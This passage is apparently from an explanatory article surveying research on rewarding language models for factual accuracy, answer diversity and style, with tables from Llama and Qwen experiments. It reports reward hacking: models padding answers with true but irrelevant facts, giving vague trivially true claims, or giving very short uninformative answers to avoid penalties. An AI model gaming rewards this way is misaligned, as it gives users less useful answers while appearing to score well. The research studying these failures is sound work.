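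They also tried a version that needed no encyclopedia. They turned each claim into a question, asked a Llama model that question 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as the score. If most of the model's answers were that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, that claim scored highly. The table shows the average number of facts per answer for the Llama 2 models, including Meta's chat version, which was trained with RLHF.

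| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Trained on a model's own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The model trained on Wikipedia checks produced more correct facts than the SFT model and fewer than half as many errors in biographies. The comparison with the chat model is less fair, since Meta trained that model for general conversation and the others were trained on exactly these two tasks. But when Tian and colleagues also trained the chat model on Wikipedia checks, its errors in biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.1 with no loss of correct facts, though its medical answers hardly changed.

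When the training signal came from the model's own consistency, its errors in biographies fell by 60%, even though no outside source identified the false claims. The model evidently had some information about which of its claims were unreliable, but its earlier training hadn't taught it to leave them out.

Paid human checkers confirmed the improvement for the older Llama 1 model, finding 85% of the facts in its biographies correct after the training, up from 58% before. The style also changed, although the training didn't target it. The sentences became simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases, which some readers might prefer. GPT-4 rated the new answers less conversational about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Less desirably, some biographies told events out of order.

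### True but beside the point

A model rewarded for truth can earn the reward by saying only what is safe. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from early experiments that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, offered more on immigration law, and then gave a long list of correct facts about the subject.

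The researchers, most of them at Meta, built a reward with three parts to block shortcuts like this one. If an answer has T checkable claims and a web search supports F of them, its reward is:

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different combinations of three rewards, for accuracy, detail and approval by an AI judge. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

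| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and approval | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weighted lightly | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weighted heavily | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

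The second combination scores best on both factual measures and worst with the judge. The model had raised its factual scores by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. This padding came from a reward that did not include approval. When the researchers added the judge's approval to the reward, most of the gain in accuracy remained and the answers became more relevant again.

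No human checked these answers. Checking them would have cost about $4 each. The researchers used different models as judges for training and evaluation, so the trained model can't have gained only by learning one judge's quirks. But all the judges may share some of the biases that audits have found.

### Approval and truth, compared directly

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, come closest to the clean test. They further trained Qwen3-8B, which had already finished post-training, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm with each of three rewards. The first was an AI judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The second scored each claim separately, as in Meta's experiments. The third gave 1 point if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted documents from the web, and 0 otherwise.

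| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| AI judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Claim-by-claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the judge's rating made long answers slightly less accurate, including those from a smaller Qwen model, whose share of false claims rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. Short answers improved a little. The difference between training on this rating and training on the truth rewards was much larger than these changes. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, so training on that rating gave the model little reward for getting the fact right. The judge was an AI, but Hosking and colleagues found a similarly weak penalty for factual errors in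 people's overall scores.

The claim-by-claim score reduced errors but also lowered the quality rating, because the model produced vague statements that were trivially true. The all-or-nothing reward mostly avoided this. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims the model dropped were wrong. Its general answers also became shorter, but the judge preferred them about as often, so at least for this model, much of the length had been padding or error.

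The gain depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the model learned to avoid errors by giving very short, uninformative answers.

The all-or-nothing reward also gives full credit for "I don't know", which contains no false claim. The original model hardly ever admitted ignorance, even when its instructions invited it to. After training, it said "I don't know" to 55% of one set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to guess, it did as well as before, so it hadn't lost any knowledge. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because training and testing give no credit for abstaining. But the researchers didn't train a version that gave "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the original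 guessing came from scoring the two alike.

These two rewards soon became standard baselines, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method against both. Later work has mostly tried to reward completeness as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts drawn from the base model's demonstrated knowledge, rewarding the model for including them and penalizing it for inventing others. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that fact-checking scores only the claims a model makes, not what it leaves out. Its reward uses a rubric for each question that lists the information a full answer should contain. Such a rubric measures substance almost directly, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is pleasant to read.

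### Rewarding the unusual answer

None of these rewards addresses sameness across answers. A truth reward scores one answer at a time, as a rater does, and repetition adds no errors, so a model can write many stories about a character named Elara without getting a lower score.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which answers go into the pairs. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using rare answers as the chosen examples and common ones as the rejected examples. Song describes the method as keeping answers that are both rare and good. If a model writes ten good stories for one prompt and eight are about Elara, DivPO compares the whole set, so it can choose one of the other two. DivPO's developers reported more variety in invented characters and in creative writing.

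Song lists two related methods. Chung and colleagues (2025) give more weight in training to answers that differ from the rest, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Like DivPO, both add information that ordinary preference judgements leave out. The reported gains from DivPO suggest that some sameness comes from how developers build the preference pairs. Verbalized Sampling recovered some variety without retraining, so the missing information may matter more than the training method.

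Making human writing the preferred answer is a more obvious remedy, but it has worked poorly. Tan and colleagues tried it with mathematics problems and with teachers' comments on school essays, using two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each DPO pair had a person's text as the chosen answer and a model's as the rejected one. They also fine-tuned the same models to imitate the human texts.

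Both methods made the wording more varied, with overlap between texts falling by 11 to 13%. The kinds of task hardly changed. About 96% of the problems asked students to compute or construct something, before and after training. Problems that ask a student to find the flaw in someone's reasoning, or to connect two representations, remained rare. Quality also fell, and only 76% of the problems the Llama model wrote after DPO were solvable.

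The essay comments suggest why. During DPO, the model learned to tell the human comments from the machine ones almost immediately because their styles differed so much. After that, it could learn little more from the pairs about what teachers ask students to do.

### Training on whole books

Imitation can work much better when the model is stronger and has more text to imitate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared passages in the style of well-known authors, some written by trained writers and some by chat models. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an individual author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages, and ordinary readers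 also shifted toward them.

A model that can satisfy expert readers after this training was probably capable of more than its default style suggested. The default style is therefore partly a result of what companies train for, and a model's ordinary output is a poor measure of its ability. But this doesn't show that training on approval had suppressed the ability, because the fine-tuning could have overridden habits from any stage of training, including imitation of other models' answers. The fine-tuning also gave the model a lot of new material, so some of the skill may be new. And the model had to write like one particular author, which gave it a definite voice to aim for that an assistant meant to suit everyone doesn't have.

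### Banning the phrase

The easiest remedy is to forbid the words that people complain about. The near-disappearance of em dashes from GPT-5.4 suggests that this can work for a single habit, but models often replace one habit with another. When GPT-6-sol used "rather than" less in its revisions, it used "X, not Y" more, and models told to avoid overused character names began repeating new ones.

Retraining can have the same result. The models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on teachers' comments learned to ask more questions, as teachers do, but they asked too many. About 42% of their comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did, and used stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" Such questions could pass the researchers' quality checks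 and still be unhelpful on a particular essay.
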